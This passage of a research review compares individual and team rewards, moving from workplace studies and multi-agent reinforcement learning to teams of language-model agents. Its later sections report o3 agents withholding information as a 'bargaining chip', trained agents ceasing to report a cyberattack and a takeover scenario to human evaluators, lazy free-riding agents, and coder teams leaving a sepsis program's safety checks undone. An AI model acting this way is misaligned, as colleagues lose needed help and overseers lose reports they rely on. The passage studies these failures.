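The result for piece rates seems to contradict the theory, because a piece rate is the purest form of individual evaluation. Drago and Garvey explain it by pointing out that colleagues deal with each other repeatedly. Suppose lending a drill costs its owner \$2 in lost time and lets a colleague on piece rates earn an extra \$5, and next week the two swap places. Refusing saves \$2 once but puts all later favours at risk. This works only among people who expect to stay, and the positive effect of piece rates appeared only in the groups with longer service, which averaged about seven years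 against three in the others. Rivals for a promotion cannot gain by trading favours in this way, because if both help equally, each has the same chance of winning as before and has spent time on helping.

Individual evaluation can therefore support shared effort that raises a colleague's own measured result, provided the colleague can return the favour. It would not get the invoicing company's dates fixed, because the tax module passes its tests whether or not the dates are clear, so the tax programmer has no favour to repay.

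Groups with profit sharing or employee share ownership reported less help, although theory predicts more. Drago and Garvey suspect free-riding, but companies may also introduce profit sharing because their staff refuse to cooperate. In the full sample, prizes still had a negative effect when Drago and Garvey compared only workgroups at the same workplace. When they applied the same test to only the groups with long service, the effects of prizes and piece rates were no longer statistically significant. The figures in the table are therefore fragile, and the explanation based on exchanging favours has little support. Their model also leaves out complementarity, because it assumes that an hour of help adds the same amount to a colleague's output however hard the colleague works.

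Boning, Ichniowski and Shaw looked for a different kind of complementarity in American steel minimills, between two management practices. They found that group pay works better with teamwork than alone, as Levenson (2011) reports in *The Economic Analysis of Teams*. Each practice makes the other more worthwhile, which can happen even if no worker's effort changes what another gains from working harder. For example, a problem-solving team may give its members a way to fix faults they already had a reason to fix.

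The effect of teams is also hard to isolate. Levenson notes that companies usually introduce teams along with other changes, such as cross-training, new machinery or a new emphasis on quality. A researcher who sees only the teams may credit them with the effect of the whole package. If the sample includes companies that introduced teams without these supporting changes, the researcher may find no effect and wrongly conclude that teams are useless.

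### When one company changes its pay

Researchers who follow a pay change inside one company avoid many of the differences between employers. Wageman (1995), in *Interdependence and Group Effectiveness*, studied 150 existing teams of service technicians at a large American corporation, which Levenson identifies as Xerox. A change in the reward system gave some teams individual rewards, some group rewards and some a mixture. Some technicians worked separately, some together and some did both.

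Teams performed best when their tasks and rewards were either both purely individual or both purely collective. Technicians who worked separately therefore had little to gain from joint evaluation. This agrees with the theoretical result that linking agents' pay has no benefit if they don't affect one another's results and know nothing that the principal doesn't.

The poor results of the mixtures are harder to reconcile with the two-agent model, in which half credit always recovers some of the surplus that no credit loses. They fit better with Itoh's conclusion that a principal should encourage either no help or a lot of it. However, the intervention changed only the rewards. The teams already had their tasks, so those with mixed tasks may also have had harder customers or worse machines. Wageman's study, like the minimill study, is evidence that task design and reward design are complements,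 but it does not measure how one technician's effort affects what a colleague gains from effort.

The company that Lee and Puranam studied instead abolished its rewards for individual performance. This rules out the simplest explanation for a rise in collaboration, that people collaborate to earn more. Even a move from fixed salaries to individual performance pay could make people collaborate for that reason, if working together helps each of them sell more. After a move to fixed salaries, selling more no longer raises anyone's pay.

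INSEAD Knowledge's *How Your Bonus Affects Your Colleague's Behaviour*, a summary of the study, describes a company with slightly more than 200 employees that sold group discounts, much as Groupon does. Its salespeople spent a long time cultivating businesses that might offer a deal, and performance pay gave them a reason to keep these leads to themselves. In 2013 the company moved them to fixed salaries over four months, in alphabetical order of surname. For a while, people on the two schemes worked side by side, and only their surnames determined who was on which. Lee and Puranam compared behaviour before and after the change across more than 46,000 deals.

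After salespeople moved from performance pay to salaries, average pay fell by about 16 per cent, and the highest earners lost nearly half of theirs. Yet people collaborated more and put more effort into their own sales. The increase was larger when more of their teammates had switched. Some salespeople changed their behaviour while still on performance pay, once their teammates had moved to salaries.

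Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory can explain part of this. People who care somewhat about the company will spend more time on unrewarded work once the reward for measured work disappears. But then their own sales effort should have fallen, and instead it rose. Lee and Puranam prefer an explanation based on Foss and Lindenberg's work, in which individual bonuses encourage people to think about their own gain, and removing the bonuses lets them see the work as a joint effort.

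The salespeople who changed before their own switch are especially informative because their pay scheme was still the same. They seem to have been responding to something about their colleagues, which looks like strategic complementarity, but the study does not establish why. Colleagues who no longer guarded their leads may have become more useful partners, or the mood in the office may have changed. Some may also have been preparing for their own switch, which was at most a few months away.

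After 12 months, collaboration was back at its old level, although sales effort remained high. This is roughly what one would expect if the switch to fixed salaries removed a reason not to collaborate but added no lasting reason to do so, since a fixed salary does not reward shared effort either. The evidence for the later months is weaker because, once the last group had switched, nobody remained on performance pay for comparison. Other changes in the company or its market could therefore have affected both collaboration and sales.

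### A randomised bonus for bakery teams

*Team Incentives and Performance* (Friebel, Heinz and colleagues, 2017) reports a randomised trial at a German bakery chain with 193 shops and 1,300 employees. Sales rose by 3 per cent in the shops randomly selected to receive a team bonus. Each dollar spent on the bonus brought in \$3.80 of sales and \$2.10 of profit. Some of the chain's managers had expected free-riding to make a team bonus useless.

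The working paper that preceded the article, Friebel, Heinz and colleagues (2015), describes the trial more fully. The researchers ranked the shops by predicted sales, paired neighbours in the ranking and chose one shop from each pair at random. From April to June 2014, a chosen shop earned €100 in any month it reached its sales target, plus €50 for each percentage point above the target, up to €300. Full-time and part-time staff shared the money in proportion to their hours. An average shop had about five eligible employees, so reaching the target was worth roughly €20 a month to each.

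A bonus gives a team a target as well as money, and people may respond to the target. Englmaier, Grimm and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Incentives in Non-Routine Analytical Team Tasks*, separated these two effects in a field experiment with more than 3,000 participants. Bonuses made teams more likely to complete an unfamiliar analytical task, and the money seems to have mattered more than the target. Describing the bonus as a gain or a loss made little difference.

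In the bakeries, almost all the extra revenue came from serving more customers, and sales per customer barely changed. Friebel and colleagues sent research assistants to 140 shops posing as ordinary customers, and found that staff with a bonus were not significantly more likely to ask whether the customer wanted anything else. The friendliness of the staff was not associated with sales. Most shops could not stay open longer because they had to keep the hours of the supermarkets they were in.

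The most likely explanation is that queues moved faster. Sales rose by 5.5 per cent in large towns, by 3.8 per cent in mid-sized towns, and not at all in villages. In large towns, office workers arrive in a rush and can easily go elsewhere. The effect was also larger where rents were higher. In interviews after the trial, shop assistants said they could help one another by having one person take the money while another fetched the bread, which is quicker than one person doing both. Someone on a quiet shift could also bake or make sandwiches so that the next shift was free to serve.

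These are good examples of shared effort, but nobody measured how much of it there was. An assistant who serves her own customers faster also shortens the queue. Sorting can hardly explain the gain, because head office hired the staff and assigned them to shops, and turnover did not change. Job satisfaction did not change either, which counts against morale as an explanation.

The trial did not compare the team bonus with bonuses for each assistant's own sales, which is the comparison that matters most for individual evaluation. Before the team bonus, sales assistants earned fixed hourly wages, and the chain did not measure their individual performance. The experiment therefore shows only that a team bonus can be better than no bonus.

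### Inferring complementarity from a tax rule

Friebel and colleagues tried to detect complementarity. About 30 per cent of the chain's employees had "mini-jobs", which paid up to €450 a month tax-free. A bonus could have pushed these employees over the limit and made all their earnings taxable, so the chain excluded them from the bonus scheme. The bonus raised sales in the half of the shops where employees with mini-jobs did the smallest share of the work, but had no effect in the other half.

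If the staff's efforts simply added up, the bonus's effect should have declined gradually as the share of excluded workers grew. The decline might even have been slight, since fewer eligible employees would split the same bonus and each would have more to gain. Friebel and colleagues therefore take the sudden drop to zero as evidence of complementarity. They also conclude that peer pressure has limits, because the employees with a bonus evidently failed to get much extra work out of the colleagues without one.

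However, the drop is almost too large for this explanation. Suppose a shop has four assistants making equal effort. If all four work 10 per cent harder, the team's effort rises by 10 per cent. If only two do, it rises by 5 per cent when efforts add up. In the formula used by Friebel and colleagues, which is the same kind that Ray and colleagues use, fairly strong complementarity, equivalent to taking the harmonic mean of the four efforts, still gives an increase of 4.8 per cent. The gain disappears only under the weakest-link rule. Unless the changes in effort are large, complementarity has to be close to its most extreme form to cancel the whole effect.

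Some bakery work may be like that, since a queue moves only as fast as the slower of the two people at the till and the bread shelf. But the shops with many mini-jobbers may have differed in other ways too. The tax rule explains why mini-jobbers got no bonus, but it doesn't explain why some shops had more of them than others. If village shops employed more of them, for instance, part of the drop could be due to location, because the bonus had no effect in villages.

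A more direct test would vary the incentives of two colleagues separately. Suppose sales in a two-person shop rise by 1 per cent if either assistant alone gets a bonus, and by 3 per cent if both do. If their efforts had no effect on each other, both bonuses together would add 2 per cent, so the remaining 1 per cent is the complementarity. A company running this test would have to choose at random which of two people doing the same job gets a bonus, and few would agree to that. The Korean company did something similar for four months by going through its staff in alphabetical order. A researcher who found the extra 1 per cent would still need to know whether it came from the way the work fits together or from people's reluctance to let down a colleague who is working hard.

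## Simulations with learning agents

Software agents are not reluctant to let down a colleague unless a researcher builds that in, so if they neglect shared work, the cause must lie in the rewards, the task or the way they learn.

Most of these simulations use multi-agent reinforcement learning. Several agents act in the same environment over thousands of rounds, called episodes. Each agent starts by acting more or less at random, receives numerical rewards, and shifts towards the actions that preceded higher rewards. The designer can base the reward on the agent's own result (individual evaluation), the group's result (joint evaluation), or a weighted mixture of the two.

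### The Cleanup game

Cleanup takes place on a grid with an orchard and a river. An agent earns 1 for each apple it picks and nothing for cleaning the river. Waste keeps collecting in the river, and apples grow more slowly as it builds up. Willis, Du and colleagues (2025) used a seven-agent version in *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*, in which apples stop growing once pollution reaches 40 per cent. Agents can remove waste only at close range. *Social diversity and social preferences in mixed-motive reinforcement learning* (2020) points out that a cleaner therefore has to leave the orchard while others go on picking. The river is the clearest simulated example of a shared state, because every agent's harvest depends on it but no agent's reward measures it.

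Agents that learn only from the apples they pick themselves clean the river too little. Willis and colleagues describe a recording in which three of the seven agents clean at the start of an episode, when there are no apples to pick. They leave for the orchard as soon as apples appear and return only when pollution has again stopped apples from growing. They clean at all because they can pick some of the resulting apples, which partly rewards them for their shared effort.

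Researchers have changed this behaviour in several ways. *Should I tear down this wall?* (2020) reports that standard learning algorithms fail at Cleanup, but that the group collects close to the largest possible number of apples when some agents gain an extra reward of 1 for each unit of waste they remove and others lose 1. In *Learning Reciprocity in Complex Sequential Social Dilemmas* (2019), a self-interested agent learns alongside partners that imitate how much others contribute. It cleans far more than it would among selfish agents, because its cleaning now leads its partners to clean more. Many versions also let agents fine one another. According to *Emergent Resource Exchange and Tolerated Theft Behavior using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023), agents learn to fine free-riders when researchers combine the fines with another mechanism, such as reputation.

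Whether cleaning efforts are complements or substitutes depends on how many agents are already cleaning. In the standard settings, at least two agents must clean at once to remove waste faster than it builds up. Willis and colleagues found that the group's harvest therefore jumped when a second agent adopted a cooperative policy. Up to that point the efforts are complements. *Exploring the Benefits of Teams in Multiagent Learning* (2022) explains that once the river is clean enough for apples to grow, they grow in proportion to its cleanliness. Further cleaning therefore adds a roughly constant amount of growth until little waste is left.

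Extra cleaners can duplicate one another's work. In *Towards a Better Understanding of Learning with Multiagent Teams* (2023), agents shared a team reward. In a team of four, two learned to clean different stretches of the river while the other two picked apples. In a team of six, three became cleaners, two of them on the same stretch, and the team earned less than the team of four.

Agents evaluated on the apples they pick themselves have another reason to treat others' cleaning as a substitute for their own. When others clean the river, each hour in the orchard yields more apples, so a self-interested agent does better to pick than to clean. A fixed working day had the same effect in the two-agent model.

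### How much of the group's reward is enough

Willis and colleagues measured how much of their reward from apples the seven agents must share before they learn to clean the river. Each agent keeps a fraction $s$ of its own reward and divides the rest equally among the other six. At $s = 1$ each agent is evaluated individually, and at $s = 1/7$ all agents receive the same team reward. The researchers first trained the agents at $s = 1$ and then lowered $s$ in steps, so the agents had to unlearn selfish behavior.

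| Fraction of own reward kept | Weight on a colleague's apple, relative to one's own | Average group reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0.33 | 0.33 | 3,646 |
| 0.29 | 0.40 | 4,173 |
| 0.25 | 0.50 | 4,613 |
| 0.22 | 0.60 | 4,289 |
| 0.18 | 0.75 | 4,313 |

The harvest stops improving once a colleague's apple counts about half as much as an agent's own. By that point, one agent in the recording had become a full-time cleaner that picked no apples and relied on its share of the apples the others picked. The threshold is approximate because the researchers ran the training only five times and the differences between neighbouring rows are small.

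In the two-agent model, by contrast, agents with half credit fell well short of the best level of shared effort. The results probably differ because an agent in Cleanup has to be in either the river or the orchard. If an hour of cleaning lets colleagues pick more than two apples for each apple the cleaner gives up, half credit is enough to send the agent to the river, and more credit doesn't change its choice. Agents in the two-agent model adjust their effort in small steps, so any reduction in credit lowers their effort.

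A full team reward did no better than the threshold mixture, and one of the five runs became unstable when agents kept very little of their own reward. Willis and colleagues suggest that agents may learn more easily at the threshold because their own apples count for more in their reward than under a team reward. *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer* (2023) shows that similar-looking games can require very different amounts of reward sharing, and that the amount depends on the number of players.

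In a third game, sharing rewards did not help. Five agents could eat red mushrooms, worth 1 to the eater, or green ones, worth 2 divided among all five. Whichever kind they ate grew back in greater numbers. Willis and colleagues found that green mushrooms were the better choice even for a selfish agent, because the other agents would later eat more of them too. But agents trained together from the start ate almost only red ones. They did not learn the value of green ones because the benefit arrived long after the choice. They learned to eat green mushrooms when the researchers started with one agent and added the others gradually.

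### Hidden gifts

Malenfant and Richards (2026), in *The challenge of hidden gifts in multi-agent reinforcement learning*, designed a game in which agents fail to learn to help each other even though helping would increase their own reward. Two agents move around a small grid. Each has a locked door, and opening it earns that agent 0.5. If both doors are open, each agent earns a further 1. There is only one key, so the first agent to use it must drop it before the other can open its door. Keeping the key brings no reward. Each agent sees only the nine squares around its position, and one that finds the key on the floor cannot tell whether the other agent left it there, so the paper calls dropping the key a "hidden gift".

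With each of the nine learning methods tested, trained agents opened both doors less often than agents that moved at random. Four of the methods, COMA, VDN, QMIX and QTRAN, were designed specifically to work out each agent's contribution to a team result. Agents trained with these four dropped the key less often than random agents and also ended up failing to open their own doors. With some of the other methods, agents learned to open their own doors but not to pass on the key.

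Part of the difficulty is that dropping the key increases reward only if the other agent can already find it and open a door, which neither agent can do reliably early in training. Suppose an untrained agent uses a dropped key successfully one time in twenty. Dropping the key after opening one's own door then adds 0.05 to expected reward, whereas dropping it beforehand puts 0.5 at risk. An agent that cannot yet distinguish these two situations does better by never dropping the key. By the time both agents can open doors, neither drops the key, so training cannot reinforce dropping it.

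Malenfant and Richards next told the agents whether their door was open and whether they were holding the key. The four methods they retested still did worse than chance, so the agents' trouble telling the two moments apart was not the whole problem.

Agents trained by a plain policy gradient, which makes an action more likely the more reward follows it, opened both doors far more often than random agents once each agent was shown its own last action. Remembering that they had dropped the key let them connect that act to the later reward. COMA and QMIX failed even with this information, as did MAPPO, a widely used method that limits how far each update can change behaviour. Malenfant and Richards suspect that the limit on updates is part of the reason, but they have not settled the question.

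The successful agents still varied a great deal in how often they cooperated, partly because the value of dropping the key keeps changing while the colleague is learning too. Malenfant and Richards derived a correction to the learning rule that accounts for this. A version they call self-correction, which uses only the agent's own behaviour, gave the most stable results. LOLA, an older method in which an agent anticipates how its colleague will learn, reached a similar typical success rate but was less stable. Self-correction doesn't need access to the colleague's policy, as LOLA does, but the designer must be able to separate the collective reward from the individual ones.

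Agents may therefore fail to learn the act that earns a joint reward, even one larger than the individual reward, unless they have some way to connect the act with the reward. If the invoicing company paid its programmers a bonus for a year without wrong invoices, a log of who changed what could help them make that connection, as the record of the last action did for the agents in this game. Communication might also help. The agents could not tell each other where they had left the key, whereas programmers and most language-model agents can share such information.

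### Why designers keep individual rewards

A group reward also includes every other agent's luck. Suppose an agent's extra effort adds 1 to the result, while luck gives each agent's result a standard deviation of 5. To measure the effect of its effort with a standard error of 0.5, an agent that sees its own result needs about 200 episodes with the extra effort and 200 without. If it sees only the sum of nine agents' results, the standard deviation is 15 and it needs about 1,800 episodes of each kind.

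Hostallero, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Inducing Cooperation through Reward Reshaping based on Peer Evaluations*, give this as one reason not to replace individual rewards with their sum, and cite earlier work in which agents with individual rewards learned faster. They add that a designer may have given agents separate rewards so that each task gets attention. In a sum, a large reward from one task can outweigh a small but important one from another.

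Their alternative keeps the individual rewards and adds peer evaluation. After each step, every agent broadcasts how much better or worse it has fared than it expected. Each agent then adds the average of its peers' signals, multiplied by a chosen weight, to its own reward. These signals resemble the Rotterdam students' votes, except that an agent reports how events affected its own prospects instead of judging who contributed most.

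### Difference rewards

A difference reward is the group's result minus the result the group would have had without one agent's action:

$$D_i = G(a) - G(a_{-i}).$$

Here $G(a)$ is the group's result when all agents act, and $G(a_{-i})$ is the result with agent $i$'s action removed and everything else unchanged. Luck that does not depend on agent $i$ appears in both terms and cancels, so the difference reward is a much clearer signal than full credit. The second term does not depend on agent $i$'s action, so the agent can raise its difference reward only by raising the group's result, the same incentive it has under full credit.

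When efforts are complements, the difference rewards add up to more than the group's result. In the two-agent model with shared benefit $B = 0.5(s_1 + s_2) + 0.6\,s_1 s_2$, two agents who contribute one unit each produce 1.6 together. If one withdraws its unit, the other produces 0.5, so each has a difference reward of 1.1 and the two rewards add up to 2.2. The extra 0.6 arises because the complementary term $0.6\,s_1 s_2$ disappears if either agent withdraws, so both receive full credit for it. If the efforts are substitutes, with a coefficient of $k = -0.3$ on $s_1 s_2$ instead of 0.6, the agents produce 0.7 together but their difference rewards add up to only 0.4.

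Counting the complementary part twice does no harm in training, but a company that paid its employees this way would owe 2.2 for work worth 1.6. It could instead use the Shapley value, which averages what an agent adds over every order in which the agents might join. An agent adds 0.5 if it joins first and 1.1 if it joins second, so each receives 0.8 and the payments add up to 1.6. But each agent then gets credit for only half of the complementary part. At $k = 0.6$, agents choosing their own effort would settle at 0.71, or 57 per cent of the best level of 1.25, whereas difference rewards would lead them to the best level.

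Difference rewards do not help a group that has not yet discovered the benefit of acting together. If an item needs two agents and one does nothing, the other's difference reward for contributing is zero.

Yasir, Howes and colleagues (2024), in *Environment Complexity and Nash Equilibria in a Sequential Social Dilemma*, trained pairs of agents with individual rewards on a task of this kind, the stag hunt. If the agents reach the stag together, each earns 25. An agent that reaches it alone loses 1, and one that reaches a plant earns 2. In three of the four versions where the stag moved at random, the pairs learned to go almost exclusively for plants. Their combined reward rarely exceeded 4, out of a possible 50.

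This probably happens because two untrained agents seldom land on a moving stag at the same moment, so they rarely learn how large the reward is. Caution is a poor explanation. If the agents made a single choice between stag and plant, hunting would have the higher expected reward for any agent that thought the other had more than a 12 per cent chance of hunting too.

### Training teams of language models

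To measure the value of one agent's cleaning in Cleanup, a designer would have to work out how many apples would have grown without it. This kind of comparison is easier with language-model agents that communicate in text. *The Trace Is the State* (2026) describes how a developer can estimate the value of any recorded message by returning to it and letting the team continue again from there. *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) applies the idea of the difference reward by examining how the team's answer would change without one agent's contribution. According to the paper, a shared reward gives an agent that contributes little or even does harm the same learning signal as its colleague.

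Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning*, studied a team of two agents trained with an existing method that rewards both for the final answer. One agent plans how to solve a mathematical problem, and the other carries out the steps. During training, the second agent became what the researchers call lazy, often just summarising or copying the planner's messages. The team's score on MATH500, a set of mathematical problems, fell from 75.0 before training to 74.4 after it. An instruction not to give trivial replies raised the score to 75.6.

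Zhang and colleagues traced part of this apparent free-riding to the training formula, which divides each conversation's influence on learning by its number of turns. If the team reaches the right answer once in two turns and once in six, each turn of the short conversation gets a weight of one half and each turn of the long one a weight of one sixth. Training therefore favours short conversations, and conversations in which one agent barely contributes tend to be short.

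Removing the division reduced the laziness but did not end it. Zhang and colleagues therefore also rewarded each message according to how much it influenced the next one, and let the second agent discard its earlier work and start again. With these changes, the score rose to 78.4. Influence is an imperfect measure of help, since a misleading message can also strongly influence the next one.

Per-agent credit has outperformed shared credit, but only under some conditions. *COSAC* (2026) trains teams of four small language models that answer science questions in turn, each seeing what the others have written. When the reward depended on the agents agreeing on the correct answer, per-agent credit reached a final reward of 0.91, compared with 0.84 for a shared-reward method. The experiment used only ten questions, so this difference could be due to chance. Per-agent credit helped most when success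 depended on agreement, which is when each agent's effort is worth little without the others'.

The benefit of per-agent credit also depends on team size. According to *Marginal-Contribution Policy Gradients under Filtered Feedback for Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026), an estimate based on removing one agent has 41 per cent as much noise as the shared reward in a team of three, and 9 per cent as much in a team of nine. A less noisy signal did not improve training in teams of three, but in teams of nine, agents with per-agent credit learned faster in 24 of 30 comparisons. One would expect this if the main drawback of a shared reward is that it varies with other agents' luck.

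Some developers combine the two kinds of reward. *Stronger-MAS* (2025) adds a weighted team reward to a separate reward for each role. For example, when one agent writes a program and another writes tests for it, the team reward is the share of trusted tests that the program passes. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), a survey, describes a system that adds each agent's Shapley value to the team reward. According to the survey, the computation becomes unmanageable in large teams because the number of possible groups of agents grows quickly.

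A shared reward can nevertheless be enough to encourage cooperation. In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) trained an organisation in which a "CEO" agent hires up to eight specialists. All the agents run on the same model, and everything they write receives the same credit, based on the organisation's total reward. Over 200 training steps, the average score on 16 benchmarks rose from 46.3 to 51.8 per cent. Although plans or offers to help and peer reviews earned no separate reward, the proportion of team runs in which a specialist planned or offered to help a colleague rose from 10 to nearly 60 per cent, and the proportion with at least one peer review rose from 40 to 67 per cent.

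Several features of the design probably made this possible. The agents share one model, so they all learn whatever one of them learns about helping. A time limit also made dividing the work worthwhile, and the researchers penalised organisations that hired too few specialists. Zarov and colleagues report that the team behind the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 instead trained only the agent that coordinates the others, citing the difficulty of assigning credit.

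The habit of helping did not carry over to every game. Zarov and colleagues tested the model at several stages of training on games it had not been trained on. In a stag hunt that needed six of eight agents to succeed, the share choosing the stag fell from 98 to 56 per cent, and agents increasingly gave the safety of the guaranteed payoff as their reason. In a game where agents could contribute to a common fund, average contributions fell from a peak of 81 per cent of what they had to about half by the end of training. When agents could punish one another, contributions stayed above 90 per cent throughout.

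In some scenarios, agents also came to report wrongdoing less often, a shared effort that the collective reward did not cover. When other agents pressed them to join a cyberattack, they refused throughout training, but the share of runs in which an agent reported the attack to the human evaluators fell from 77 per cent at the first test to zero by the end. Reporting also collapsed in a scenario about taking control from a human committee, while in one about a falsified safety report it fell and then recovered. Zarov and colleagues suspect that reporting declined because training never rewarded it, but they did not test this. If they are right, a joint reward can leave out a shared state that the principal values, just as individual rewards do.

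### The limits of adding measures

A designer could respond by adding a reward for reporting, another for clear dates and another for every other shared state that turns out to matter. In *Hoping for A to Z While Rewarding Only A*, Ethiraj and Levinthal (2009) simulated organisations in which this approach stops improvement.

Each organisation makes 24 yes-or-no decisions, and each decision contributes a random amount between 0 and 1 to each of its goals. The goals are therefore almost uncorrelated. In each period the organisation tries reversing one decision, and it keeps the change only if performance does not fall on any goal. Average performance starts at 0.5. It rises to about 0.66 with one goal and to 0.58 with two, but does not improve with eight.

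When decisions do not affect one another, a change is as likely to harm a goal as to help it. The chance that a change is acceptable, meaning that it harms no goal, is therefore one in two with one goal, one in four with two, and one in 256 with eight. With eight goals and 24 decisions to choose from, fewer than one organisation in ten could find any acceptable change. Ethiraj and Levinthal found much the same pattern when decisions did affect one another.

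Ethiraj and Levinthal tested three remedies. The organisation could pursue only one goal, pursue the goals one after another, or give each department its own. With four goals, the remedies worked about equally well. With eight, dividing the goals among departments worked best. Dividing the goals is individual evaluation by sub-goal, the arrangement that leaves the invoicing company's dates unfixed. It worked because the simulated departments had few links with one another. When the departments were linked more closely, each one's improvements kept undoing those of the others, and the advantage of dividing the goals shrank.

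The halt also depends on the assumption that managers cannot trade a loss on one goal against a gain on another. Ethiraj and Levinthal defend this assumption as realistic for people, but acknowledge that the problem disappears without it. A learning agent given a weighted sum of eight measures can make such trades, although somebody has to choose the weights. The problem returns if a developer accepts a change only when it makes none of the eight measures worse, as many software teams do with their automated tests.

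## Experiments with teams of language-model agents

A developer can build a team of language-model agents without training a model, by starting several copies of an existing one and giving each a written role and task. In most experiments with such teams, the only evaluation is therefore a line of text, such as a revenue figure or the name of the module an agent has to write.

### When helping costs nothing

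Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026), in *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, removed almost every reason for an agent to withhold help. Ten agents running on the same model work for an imaginary company for 20 rounds. They start with 100 pieces of information divided among them. Each agent always has two open tasks, and each task requires four pieces. A public directory shows who holds what. Agents can request and send as many pieces as they like, sending is free, and the sender keeps a copy.

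A finished task adds $10,000 to the revenue of the agent that submits it, and a board shows every agent's revenue. Helping another agent doesn't change the helper's own revenue, but all agents are instructed to cooperate and maximise the revenue of the whole system, so they should help one another. Agents complete about 204 tasks if they request everything they need, send everything others request and submit finished tasks immediately.

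Unanswered requests do a lot of damage because a task is worth nothing until all four pieces have arrived. If holders answer 60 per cent of requests, an agent gets all four pieces only 13 per cent of the time.

Yadav and colleagues automated one half of the exchange at a time to find out whether agents were unwilling to help or bad at the job. In one version, the system answered every request truthfully, so agents only had to ask and submit. In the other, the system sent all the necessary requests, and agents decided whether to answer. The table shows output as a percentage of the 204 tasks.

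| Model | Nothing automated | Help automated | Requests automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79 | 89 | 99 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65 | 80 | 91 |
| o3-mini | 50 | 92 | 17 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 46 | 76 | 71 |
| GPT-5-mini | 39 | 95 | 19 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 31 | 26 | 86 |
| o3 | 17 | 95 | 15 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 6 | 14 | 30 |

All eight models date from 2025. Agents running on OpenAI's o3 completed 17 per cent of the possible tasks, while those running on the weaker o3-mini completed 50 per cent. Both completed more than 90 per cent when help was automated, so they could ask for help and submit at the right time, but less than 20 per cent when requests were automated instead. Yadav and colleagues conclude that o3, o3-mini and GPT-5-mini withheld information.

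The private notes that agents wrote before acting support this conclusion for o3. In 39 per cent of its notes, o3 wrote about withholding information or using it as leverage. In one, it called a piece of data "a great bargaining chip", although the company had no market and nothing to bargain for. Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro never wrote about doing either.

The evidence that o3-mini withheld help is weaker. When nothing was automated, it answered 95 per cent of requests, and only 0.1 per cent of its notes mentioned withholding or leverage. When requests were automated, it answered 77 per cent but submitted only 61 per cent of the tasks it could have finished. Some of its lost output therefore came from failing to submit tasks, which the test does not separate from failing to help. The stream of automatic requests may have distracted the agents from their own tasks.

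Yadav and colleagues also tried three remedies. The first was a protocol that told agents to request everything they needed, send what others requested and submit immediately. It doubled GPT-5-mini's output and raised o3's by 83 per cent. The second was a bonus of $1,000, a tenth of a task's value, for each piece sent. It nearly tripled o3's output, from 34 tasks to 100.

The third remedy, limited visibility, hid the other agents' revenues, the public notices and each agent's own earlier notes. GPT-4.1-mini went from 12 tasks to 25 and o3-mini improved by 29 per cent, but Claude Sonnet 4 got 15 per cent worse. Because the remedy hid all three things at once, the results do not show whether the revenue board had made the agents competitive.

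According to Yadav and colleagues, bonuses help models unwilling to cooperate, and protocols help less competent models. Only the results for o3 clearly fit this claim. For the other seven models, including o3-mini and GPT-5-mini, the protocol raised output more than the bonus did.

### Nobody checks the whole

In this experiment, agents helped by sending something to a particular colleague who had asked for it, but nobody asks for help on behalf of a shared state. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) studied teams whose members each built part of a system that had to be safe as a whole.

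The main task was to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treatment cost $4,000 per patient, discharge cost $500, and a missed case was fatal. The instructions set a safety goal of catching at least 95 per cent of cases and a business goal of spending at most $1,000 per patient on average. No program could meet both goals, because 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis and the budget allowed treatment for only 14.

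Sometimes one agent did all the work. In the basic team, a manager agent split the program into eight modules and assigned each to a different coder agent. The coders could not message one another, but they could all run the shared code. Srinivasan and colleagues measured safety as the percentage of sepsis cases that the finished program detected.

Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, scored 59 percentage points lower as a team than as a single agent. The gap was 36 points for Claude Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but only 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6.

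Srinivasan and colleagues attribute most of the gap to diffusion of responsibility, a term from research on bystanders, who are less likely to help in an emergency when others are present. Here it means that agents that would prevent a harm alone fail to do so in a team. *EAIR* (2026), a catalogue of risks in companies' multi-agent systems, describes how this looks in the records: a required check has no clear owner, each participant's record points to someone else, and the case may close with the check undone. The invoicing company's date format would fit this description.

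A team can fail to protect its patients if nobody runs the assembled program on real data, or if someone runs it and sees that it misses cases but leaves the repair to others. Srinivasan and colleagues had another model read every agent's transcript and record whether any agent had tested the whole program, noticed harm to patients and tried to fix it. With Mythos Preview, teams tested the whole program less often than single agents did, noticed harm less often, and were less likely to repair what they found. Averaged over the five models, the basic teams noticed harm in only 27 per cent of runs.

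Srinivasan and colleagues used a mediation analysis to estimate how much of the difference in safety these behaviours can account for. They first calculated how much safer each arrangement was than the basic team, then repeated the calculation while holding constant whether anyone had tested, noticed harm or attempted a repair. If those behaviours explain the difference, it should shrink towards zero in the second calculation.

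| Arrangement | Safety gain over basic team, in points | Gain with the three behaviours held constant |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24.1 | 3.9 |
| Team with group chat | 12.5 | 3.2 |
| Team with a safety lead | 26.4 | 6.4 |
| Team with a written safety specification | 15.2 | 14.4 |
| Team with both lead and specification | 31.8 | 12.0 |

The three behaviours account for 84 per cent of the single agent's advantage, with most of that coming from attempted repairs. Holding testing and discovery constant reduces the advantage from 24 points to 17, and also holding attempted repairs constant reduces it to 4.

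These percentages do not establish causes, because Srinivasan and colleagues assigned the arrangements at random but left the agents to determine whether any of them tested or repaired the program. The model that read the transcripts was also given each run's final result beforehand, which may have made it more likely to identify a repair attempt in a run that ended well. It had to support every finding with a quotation, which limits this bias.

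Diffusion of responsibility explains much less in a second task, where agents built a news recommender that had to attract views while avoiding misinformation. Mythos Preview teams scored 3 points lower than a single agent, and teams of the other four models scored 12 to 17 points lower. The same three behaviours accounted for only 16 per cent of the single agent's advantage, and this share was not statistically significant. Teams noticed misinformation in 7 per cent of runs.

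### Separate users, one budget

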